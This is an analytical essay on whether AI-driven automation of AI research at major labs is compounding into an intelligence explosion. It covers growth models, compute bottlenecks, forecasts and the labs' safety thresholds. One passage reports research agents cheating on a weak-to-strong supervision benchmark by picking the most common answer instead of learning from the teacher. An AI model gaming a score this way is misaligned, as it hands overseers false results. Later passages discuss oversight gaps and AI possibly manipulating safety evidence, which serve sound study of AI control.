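*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains why. The method corrects the weak teacher's labels using the strong model's own preferences between pairs of answers. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many of the labels. The team suspects that it elicited them poorly, since it tried only one simple way of asking. More generally, agents that can test thousands of ideas against one score tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they have, which other models and data may not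 share.

Anthropic's summary says the transferred method was the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had closed 78% of the gap. It is therefore unclear how the method that closed 97% would perform in production.

The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, which someone who saw only the scores might have taken for discoveries.

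An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested human guidance more directly and produced methods that transferred better. Agents were set to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. They had to improve several benchmarks at once without seeing the test questions. Their best methods also worked on a hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

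Experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They then started 30 new runs from a human proposal and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. The human proposals did not improve the results. But both groups of agents had read the same survey of earlier research, so neither worked without human ideas. The result suggests only that, on a problem with good benchmarks, an experienced researcher's suggestion adds little to what the agents can find in the literature.

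In an early trial of more consequential work, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how to further train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored close to the released model on the same ten problems, using only about 2,400 training examples. One Claude model did part of the work of building another, but people chose which part and how to measure it.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind claim

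In October 2025, Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have AI systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. In July 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern-level goal.

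OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark for its automated intern, so outsiders can't check exactly what it achieved. The frequent interventions don't disprove the claim, because human interns need correcting too. But OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks, so it doesn't require the system to learn which problems matter to a team, as a human intern would over several months.

OpenAI's goal for 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI could meet that goal and still be at the third level, where agents run whole projects that people choose. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

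Google DeepMind's agents run some of the experiments for the next Gemini model, but the company does not claim to have achieved full recursive self-improvement. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, told Axios that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on recursive self-improvement (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He added that systems were not yet getting better on their own (quoted in Parekh, *AI*).

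Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that each generation of Gemini is a hand-built one-off, according to *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026). If every generation needs new decisions about how to build it, Google has no finished recipe to give its agents. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents help design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and fix bugs, and that humans will keep oversight.

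DeepMind's ambitions go further than this. Its strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, described the industry's enormous spending on AI as a bet on recursive self-improvement, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

### Does human direction keep the loop slow?

One objection to this evidence is that people still do the most important part, choosing what to work on. An agent that works on the wrong problem is of little use, however well it runs experiments. Anthropic raises this objection itself and gives three replies.

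Its first reply is that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents do well. The NanoGPT speedrun partly supports this, since ideas invented during the contest contributed only a factor of 1.6 to a 31-fold speed-up.

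But ideas that contestants imported from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, and someone had to invent those too. Most of the experts and the better models in TasteVal also combined published methods. Routine work can produce a lot of progress when it draws on a large stock of ideas, and the stock that today's agents use comes from decades of human research. It is unclear how long agents could keep making progress if people stopped contributing new ideas.

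Anthropic also argues that the acceleration will compound even if Claude never develops good research judgment. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If setting direction is 5% of the work and can't be sped up, doing everything else instantly would make research at most 20 times as fast, or 10 times as fast if it is 10% of the work.

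Those are very high limits, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the share. If direction-setting includes designing experiments and interpreting the results, it could easily have taken 30% of researchers' time before AI, and the limit would be only a 3.3-fold speedup. A fixed limit also doesn't produce compounding acceleration. Research would speed up as agents took over the routine work, then continue at the new pace. For the gains to keep compounding this way, the human share would have to keep shrinking, so this supposedly conservative argument depends on agents acquiring at least some of the judgment they are assumed to lack.

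The third reply is that AI systems are acquiring research judgment. Anthropic suggests that it may be like explaining why a joke is funny, something AI systems fail at for a while and then learn. Results on the next-step test and TasteVal are evidence for this, and TasteVal's compute multiplier has risen so quickly that it is hard to argue that current training methods can't produce judgment. But both tests start after someone has chosen the problem, so a model could become excellent at finding the next step in an investigation without learning which investigations are worth starting.

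Anthropic adds in its report on the weak supervision project that agents might make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas cheaply. That worked when each training run took less than two hours and the scoring was automatic. It would work less well for the main training methods of a frontier model, where a single test can cost millions of dollars. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, a researcher with half the judgment needs twice the computing time to get the same result, so good judgment becomes more valuable as experiments become more expensive.

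The human share of the work might not shrink as agents improve. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. There are already signs of this. As agents wrote more code at Anthropic, review became a bottleneck. As agents took over proposing and testing ideas in the supervision project, Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was moving to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. People who once ran experiments now have to decide what counts as a good result, which is arguably harder.

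I think the objection is wrong about research within a well-defined problem, where human guidance already seems to add little, but still largely right about choosing the problem and deciding how to measure success.

There are far fewer of these choices than experiments, so they needn't slow research much from day to day, but a bad one can still waste months of very fast work.

A direct test would let agents choose the problems for part of a company's research and compare their findings with those of people using the same amount of compute. Google DeepMind may be close to having such a comparison, since its agents already decide which experiments to run with their share of the lab's compute. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones, because it would show how much a company's leaders trust their agents'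 judgment. Google DeepMind has not published this ratio.

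## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself or levels off

If agents make a company's research ten times as productive and then stop improving, the company gets a burst of progress, uses up the easier ideas and returns to its old pace, though it keeps the better software. If the agents go on improving at a constant rate, the company can hold a faster pace for years. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. These outcomes look much the same in their first year, and Anthropic has been working at about double its old pace for only about a year.

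### The condition for acceleration

The usual starting point is a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both apply it to AI research. If A is the level of a company's software and R is its research input, then

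growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how strongly growth responds to research input, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth that the same amount of research produces.

When people do the research, R grows through hiring. Growth in A stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, in which case A grows λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or roughly how many times software doubles when research input doubles once.

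A single jump in productivity therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and agents suddenly multiply R by ten. Software at first improves ten times as fast, but ideas get harder to find and growth falls back to the rate that hiring supports. The company ends up with software ten times better than it would otherwise have had, but improving at the old pace. To sustain twice the old pace, it needs research input that grows at twice the old rate.

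Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. Small differences add up.

| λ, with β = 1 | Change in growth at each doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
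|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% slower | a quarter of the original | 10 years |
| 1.0 | none | unchanged | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 15% faster | four times the original | 2.9 years |

With λ at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in just under four years, so some limit outside the formula would have to end the acceleration before then. With λ at 0.8, ten doublings take a decade, but they still make the software about a thousand times better.

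Most economists set λ at or below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Growth can still accelerate, since β can also be below 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the return is still 1.2, but the growth rate rises by only 7% with each doubling.

### Partial automation raises the bar

Research input grows in step with software only if AI can do every task. If people must do some of them, those tasks eventually hold back the rest, however many AI researchers the company runs. In Tadepalli's model, the most that research can speed up is

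(human-only share of tasks)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), a human-only share of 10% limits the speed-up to tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold.

For the gains to compound, the share of tasks that only people can do must keep shrinking fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.61, that share must fall by at least 24% each time A doubles. If σ is 0, it must halve. The earlier condition must also hold, because agents that can do more kinds of work without becoming more efficient only spread the same chips over more tasks. AI systems therefore have to take over new tasks and do the old ones with less compute, and the slower of these two trends limits how fast the gains compound.

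No public list shows which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the first trend from METR's time horizons, assuming that agents can do every task shorter than their horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test set that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. On this measure, progress is 3.45 times as fast as compounding requires.

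The 60% looks much too high for real research. The best horizon rose from an hour and a half in early 2025 to about a working week in November 2026, which is nearly five doublings. If each doubling had cut the remaining human work by 60%, people would now do little more than 1% of the work they still had to do in early 2025. METR's staff chose the test tasks, which did not have to match how researchers spend their hours. Even so, the condition in Tadepalli's model would fail only if the result were wrong by a factor of more than three.

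### Estimates of the return to research

The other trend, efficiency, is much closer to the line. Tadepalli estimates that better software cuts the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07. Tadepalli compares it with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

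| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |

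Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. When Tadepalli drew the model's inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions for compounding held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe the past.

The largest unknown is how fast efficiency improves. Compounding happened in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published figures for algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold a year for all stages of training combined.

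The research input is uncertain too. Tadepalli counts only staff, but companies also acquired more chips over those years. If research input were half staff and half experiment compute, and that compute grew as fast as the total stock of AI chips, 3.3-fold a year, the same efficiency gains would imply a return of about 0.9, which is low enough to change the result from slow acceleration to slow decline.

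Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of their own productivity gains, they estimate an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents came out. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so acceleration could soon sustain itself.

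They published this in September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, but that report doesn't clearly change the answer. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift is among the highest based on it. If that whole uplift built up over a year in which Anthropic's own index rose about 29 points, it works out to about 8% per point, and labour is only one part of research input. The comparison is rough because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's. But it shows that a company can double its pace while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

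### The dispute over experiment compute

All these conditions are harder to meet if research also needs chips for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to an acceleration driven by software alone.

A careful researcher can get more out of each experiment by designing it better or running it at small scale first. The dispute is about how far this can go. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the answer to their title question depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between research compute and labour, once AI can fully replace human researchers.

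| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share greater than β |
| Below 1 | β below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is very unlikely to hold. If ideas got easier to find as software improved, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the companies bought far more compute for each employee, as they would if compute can easily replace labour. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes and a software explosion plausible.

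In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the best models instead of units of compute. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper, because the best models grew so fast. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

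The two answers come from the same 27 yearly observations, so the result depends on the choice of model, and the data can't settle which one is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The researcher Josh You, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

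Greenblatt's formula for software progress has an exponent of 0.55 on labour and is the middle case, where σ is exactly 1. For the speed-up to feed on itself, the return to research therefore has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. Of the central estimates above, only Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is high enough.

Davidson notes that METR's report tests only the most extreme version of the compute objection. If compute merely caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, progress so far would look the same. Davidson therefore thinks the question of compounding "could still go either way".

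Davidson also raises a different form of the objection, that some of the best algorithms may work only at large scale, so researchers discover them only when they have bigger clusters. Pachocki made a similar point about OpenAI's own history. If they are right, small experiments would not help much, even if an agent designed them well, because they could never reveal those algorithms.

### Review, training time, chips and data

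Companies also have to turn a good experiment into a better model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this using the share of each gain that survives development and the delay before that gain speeds up research. Suppose each 1% gain in research ability could produce a further 1.2%, but reviewers and engineers can use only 70% of what the agents produce. The further gain is then 0.84%, so each round is smaller than the last and the speed-up fades, though it would have grown if people could use everything the agents produced.

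Human review doesn't have to cause this. In the same model, a company can keep many people involved and lose little if those people evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. Companies can also have AI do part of the checking, as Anthropic has done with code review. But an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, and a faulty change to a large training run can waste weeks.

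Long training runs mainly affect how long each round of the loop takes. If each round makes research 20% faster, four rounds roughly double its speed, which takes two years with six-month rounds and four months with one-month rounds. Companies can shorten the wait by improving models after pretraining or by making a finished model cheaper to run. In Tadepalli's model, cheaper running is the kind of efficiency that matters, because it lets the company run more AI researchers immediately. Gains that need a new pretraining run still feed back into research slowly.

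Chip supply currently helps more than it hinders. Kwa notes that compute is roughly tripling each year, which, using Greenblatt's exponents, increases research input about 1.6-fold a year by itself. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would run about five times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the wider economy may come to limit growth in compute.

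But a company with better models earns more, so it can buy more chips and train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating inside AI companies and could drive acceleration even if software alone could not. They expect it to be slower than the software loop because it depends on factories and power stations. Growth in the supply of chips raises the pace of progress, but makes it accelerate only if that growth itself speeds up.

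A shortage of training data could also limit the speed-up. Forethought replies that software progress includes getting the same capability from less data, so a loop driven by software doesn't need the data supply to grow as fast as it has. This is a good answer for coding and mathematics, where programs can generate and check new problems, but a weaker one for skills that models can learn only from slow real-world feedback.

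Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Outsiders can't judge how well supported this finding is because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. The finding also covers only a year, which is too short to rule out most of the limits above.

### What forecasters expected

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading company that makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. These figures apply to algorithms alone, so they have to be converted before they can be compared with METR's estimate of the overall pace. Lifland and colleagues did this and found that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 is about five months ahead of the scenario.

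Many of the same people had since become more cautious. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that their timelines had shortened only slightly. They preferred to take the coding speed-up minus one, estimate how quickly it doubles, and extend the trend. Less than three months later, METR reported results that exceeded their most aggressive forecast.

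Greenblatt's expectation of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026 also looks too low, though it could still be right given METR's uncertainty. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

In *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, the author guessed that companies' internal research would become about twice as fast when models reached a time horizon, or task length, of about six months, which might happen in early 2028. METR estimated a doubling when the best horizon was about a working week. Either agents help with research much earlier than the author expected, or something besides agents caused much of the doubling.

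METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, started from the idea that agents might match people on months-long research projects in under a decade. If the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling at the current rate, it would grow from one week to three months in a little over a year. That applies to tasks like those in METR's tests, where agents do better than in ordinary research, but it is still far sooner than a decade.

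Forecast timelines became much shorter in November. In the AI Futures Project's new update, every author expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

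Their methods give different dates for the arrival of a superhuman researcher. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gives the end of 2027, and extrapolating staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's speed-up of 1.7 in November. But the model had given such futures very little weight, so this filter keeps its most extreme cases. When they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moves later.

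People who accept much of the same evidence still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of one that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agree that even 20% would call for serious preparation. They differ more on timing, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

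### Cotra's extrapolation

Drawing on METR's report, Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She reasons that better models speed up researchers further, so the next improvements arrive sooner and produce still better models. A researcher who now does in about a month what used to take a year would soon need even less time.

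A simplified calculation shows why the dates are so early. Suppose that over the last year Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate, and that this progress doubled the company's pace. If the pace doubles again each time the company makes that much progress, the next doubling would take about nine months, the one after that about four and a half months, and the third about two. The total time approaches a limit of about 1.4 years, however many doublings follow.

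The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The same calculation gives 0.9 years if the past year's speed-up was 3, 1.9 years if it was 1.7, and 3.8 years if it was 1.3. All three speed-ups are within or at the edges of the range that METR would not find surprising, so the extrapolation can't determine a date even if its logic is right.

The logic also holds only if several things are true at once. AI must have caused most of the speed-up. If reasoning training or new staff caused it, better models would not necessarily speed up the next round. The return to research must stay above the threshold as ideas get harder to find, and experiments must not run short of compute. The available estimates put both close to even odds or leave them open. Companies must also keep developing AI at full speed.

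Faster AI research might not lead straight to superintelligence. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI system could become superhuman at improving training code and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues model the same possibility, with "narrow" capabilities accelerating while "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy, do not.

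Forethought disagrees about the last step, arguing that if AI researchers invent an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, it will probably work on real-world tasks too, and the AI systems can test it on some of those tasks as they go. That is plausible, but no one has yet built such an algorithm, and the extrapolation depends on having one within months.

### The case that the faster pace is temporary

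The simplest reason to expect a slowdown is that AI may help with only some parts of a model's design. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose that two necessary processes each use half of a company's training compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by 90% makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even cutting it to zero only doubles efficiency. Progress looks explosive while agents are improving the first process, then stalls unless they also learn to improve the second.

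Some improvements also have natural limits. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so the gains that are easiest to automate may be among the first to run out. But other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may keep improving.

*METR Time Horizons* shares Popst's view that the boost from scaling up reinforcement learning can't last. It expected time horizons, which began growing about twice as fast in 2024, to return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027. One reader already saw signs of this in horizons at an 80% success rate, which seemed to jump with early reasoning models and then return to their old growth rate.

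A temporary speed-up would still matter. If models' horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years instead of every seven, they would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. Models would stay about two years ahead of that trend even after growth slowed to its old rate. With that lead, agents could also help research enough for the loop to sustain itself, so a slowdown in one cause of progress need not end the acceleration.

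The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026, when horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. The author had allowed until the end of 2027 for a full return to the old trend, and had acknowledged that better tools and models might instead speed up research enough to bend the curve upwards.

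## How laboratories define, report and respond to acceleration

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on measurements of its current models. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige the company to slow down.

### Anthropic's threshold

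The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Version 3.4, in force since July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

The other is for AI capabilities to improve at twice a baseline rate. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

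Progress has to be twice as fast as either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. If new training methods alone had raised Anthropic's pace to 1.5 times its old level for three generations, the company would have to reach three times the old level rather than twice. METR thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the recent acceleration, so the choice of baseline could decide whether a doubling counts.

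Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, that would take a researcher uplift of about 7.4.

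The policy's February version described the doubling as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's change log that readers could take this to mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April it specified that it meant capabilities. The company called this a minor clarification, but if the threshold had referred to productivity, Anthropic might already have met it, since the median respondent in its March staff poll reported producing four times as much with AI.

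The policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, because measurements come late. Benchmark scores reflect research that a company finished months earlier. If a company's pace of progress doubles and it takes six months to notice, its models will by then have improved as much as they used to in a year. Counting expected progress avoids this delay, but outsiders can't check the result without seeing the company's forecasts.

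To meet the threshold, AI's contribution to the acceleration only has to be plausible. That low standard is sensible for an early warning, but meeting the threshold doesn't prove that AI caused the acceleration.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

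OpenAI's lower level measures help to researchers, which Anthropic deliberately excludes. OpenAI's upper level requires a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's threshold only a doubling, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's upper level. In Anthropic's example, five years' progress in one year would be about 59,000-fold growth in effective compute.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels in 2025. The company would reach the first when using AI made progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the second when AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The second level is easier to reach than full replacement of Anthropic's research staff, because it requires AI to match only one team at a time. Both frameworks predate the acceleration of 2026, and the companies may have changed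 their levels since.

### What Anthropic said during 2026

Anthropic expressed far less concern in February. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its new policy, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from" being able to fully automate research and development. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest rating it gave any of the four risks it assessed. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had warned that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, when it ruled that the model had not crossed an older research threshold. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because Anthropic's staff survey was flawed.

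In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described itself as still well short of a doubling.

By August Anthropic's assessment had changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model from customers doesn't by itself weaken the feedback loop, which depends on the models a company's own researchers and agents can use.

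The public version of this report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

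The public wording was literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. If the evidence can't show whether a figure is above or below the threshold, a company should report the figure and its range, not only that it was above or below.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the date the report covers, were low. But it thought the models could plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR mainly objected to how Anthropic described a close judgement.

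Anthropic's warnings to investors then changed quickly, as Zinner found by comparing three versions of its prospectus.

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
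| 10 November | The company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The statement of 9 November comes from the documentation for Mythos 5.2, not from the prospectus. The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected pace. Still, the filing omits most of what readers need to judge the decision. Anthropic doesn't say which future models it means, how much it expects them to speed up progress, or when. The evidence it redacted from METR's assessment also included forecasts for future models.

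Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, version 3.4 was still current.

Four days before Anthropic's determination, Cotra had concluded that the company had crossed the threshold on observed progress alone. Anthropic explicitly based its determination on expectations, so it doesn't confirm Cotra's conclusion. The company could accept that METR's evidence was serious without agreeing that the doubling had already happened.

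### What companies could measure and publish

Anthropic chose which indicators to use, what to redact and how to describe the result. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that companies track a broader set of measures, and that governments and independent researchers help collect them.

| Question | Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up safety research as much as research on capabilities? | Scores on research tasks; staff surveys | Randomised comparisons of people and AI |
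| Can people still oversee the work? | AI's use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; what AI systems have permission to do | Incidents of AI subverting controls; reviews of how well past oversight worked |
| How much research has AI taken over? | Number of researchers; how companies divide their compute; share of spending that goes to capital | How researchers spend their time |

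No single measure would be enough to show that AI is automating research. A company could spend more on chips because it is training a larger model or because AI is replacing its researchers. But if its researchers also spent less time on experiments while the number of experiments rose, automation would be the more likely explanation.

Chan and colleagues are especially interested in what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If AI makes more of the high-stakes decisions and its work contains more errors, the combination should worry a company more than either trend alone. But agents could also narrow the gap, because they leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with human staff.

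Companies may reasonably object to publishing some of this. For example, competitors could use a breakdown of a company's compute use to infer which methods it considers promising. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. But a total can hide one company's acceleration. If one of five equally sized companies doubled its pace and the others didn't change, the total would rise by only 20%.

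OpenAI went further in September 2026, calling for a legal requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It promised to keep reporting "even without such a requirement", while protecting security and proprietary information. A requirement would have to specify what to measure, because otherwise companies could satisfy it by reporting code volume and agent use.

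No law seems to require companies to measure or publish how much AI speeds up their research. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe a measure of research acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for voluntarily disclosing alarming information in August. Anthropic's November determination appeared in a prospectus because companies that sell shares have to warn investors about important risks, but a company that stays private has no such reason to publish one.

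### What happens once a company meets the threshold

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical work in its internal AI development and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It wants its own testers to be better at getting around its safeguards than all participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined. Outside experts would review its reports on this work.

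Anthropic recommends more demanding standards for the whole industry. Developers should be able to make a strong case that even a state-backed group couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. They should also have controls that stop insiders, including the chief executive, from misusing models. They should show that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

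That last standard is hard to meet when AI does much of the safety analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence that Claude itself is safe.

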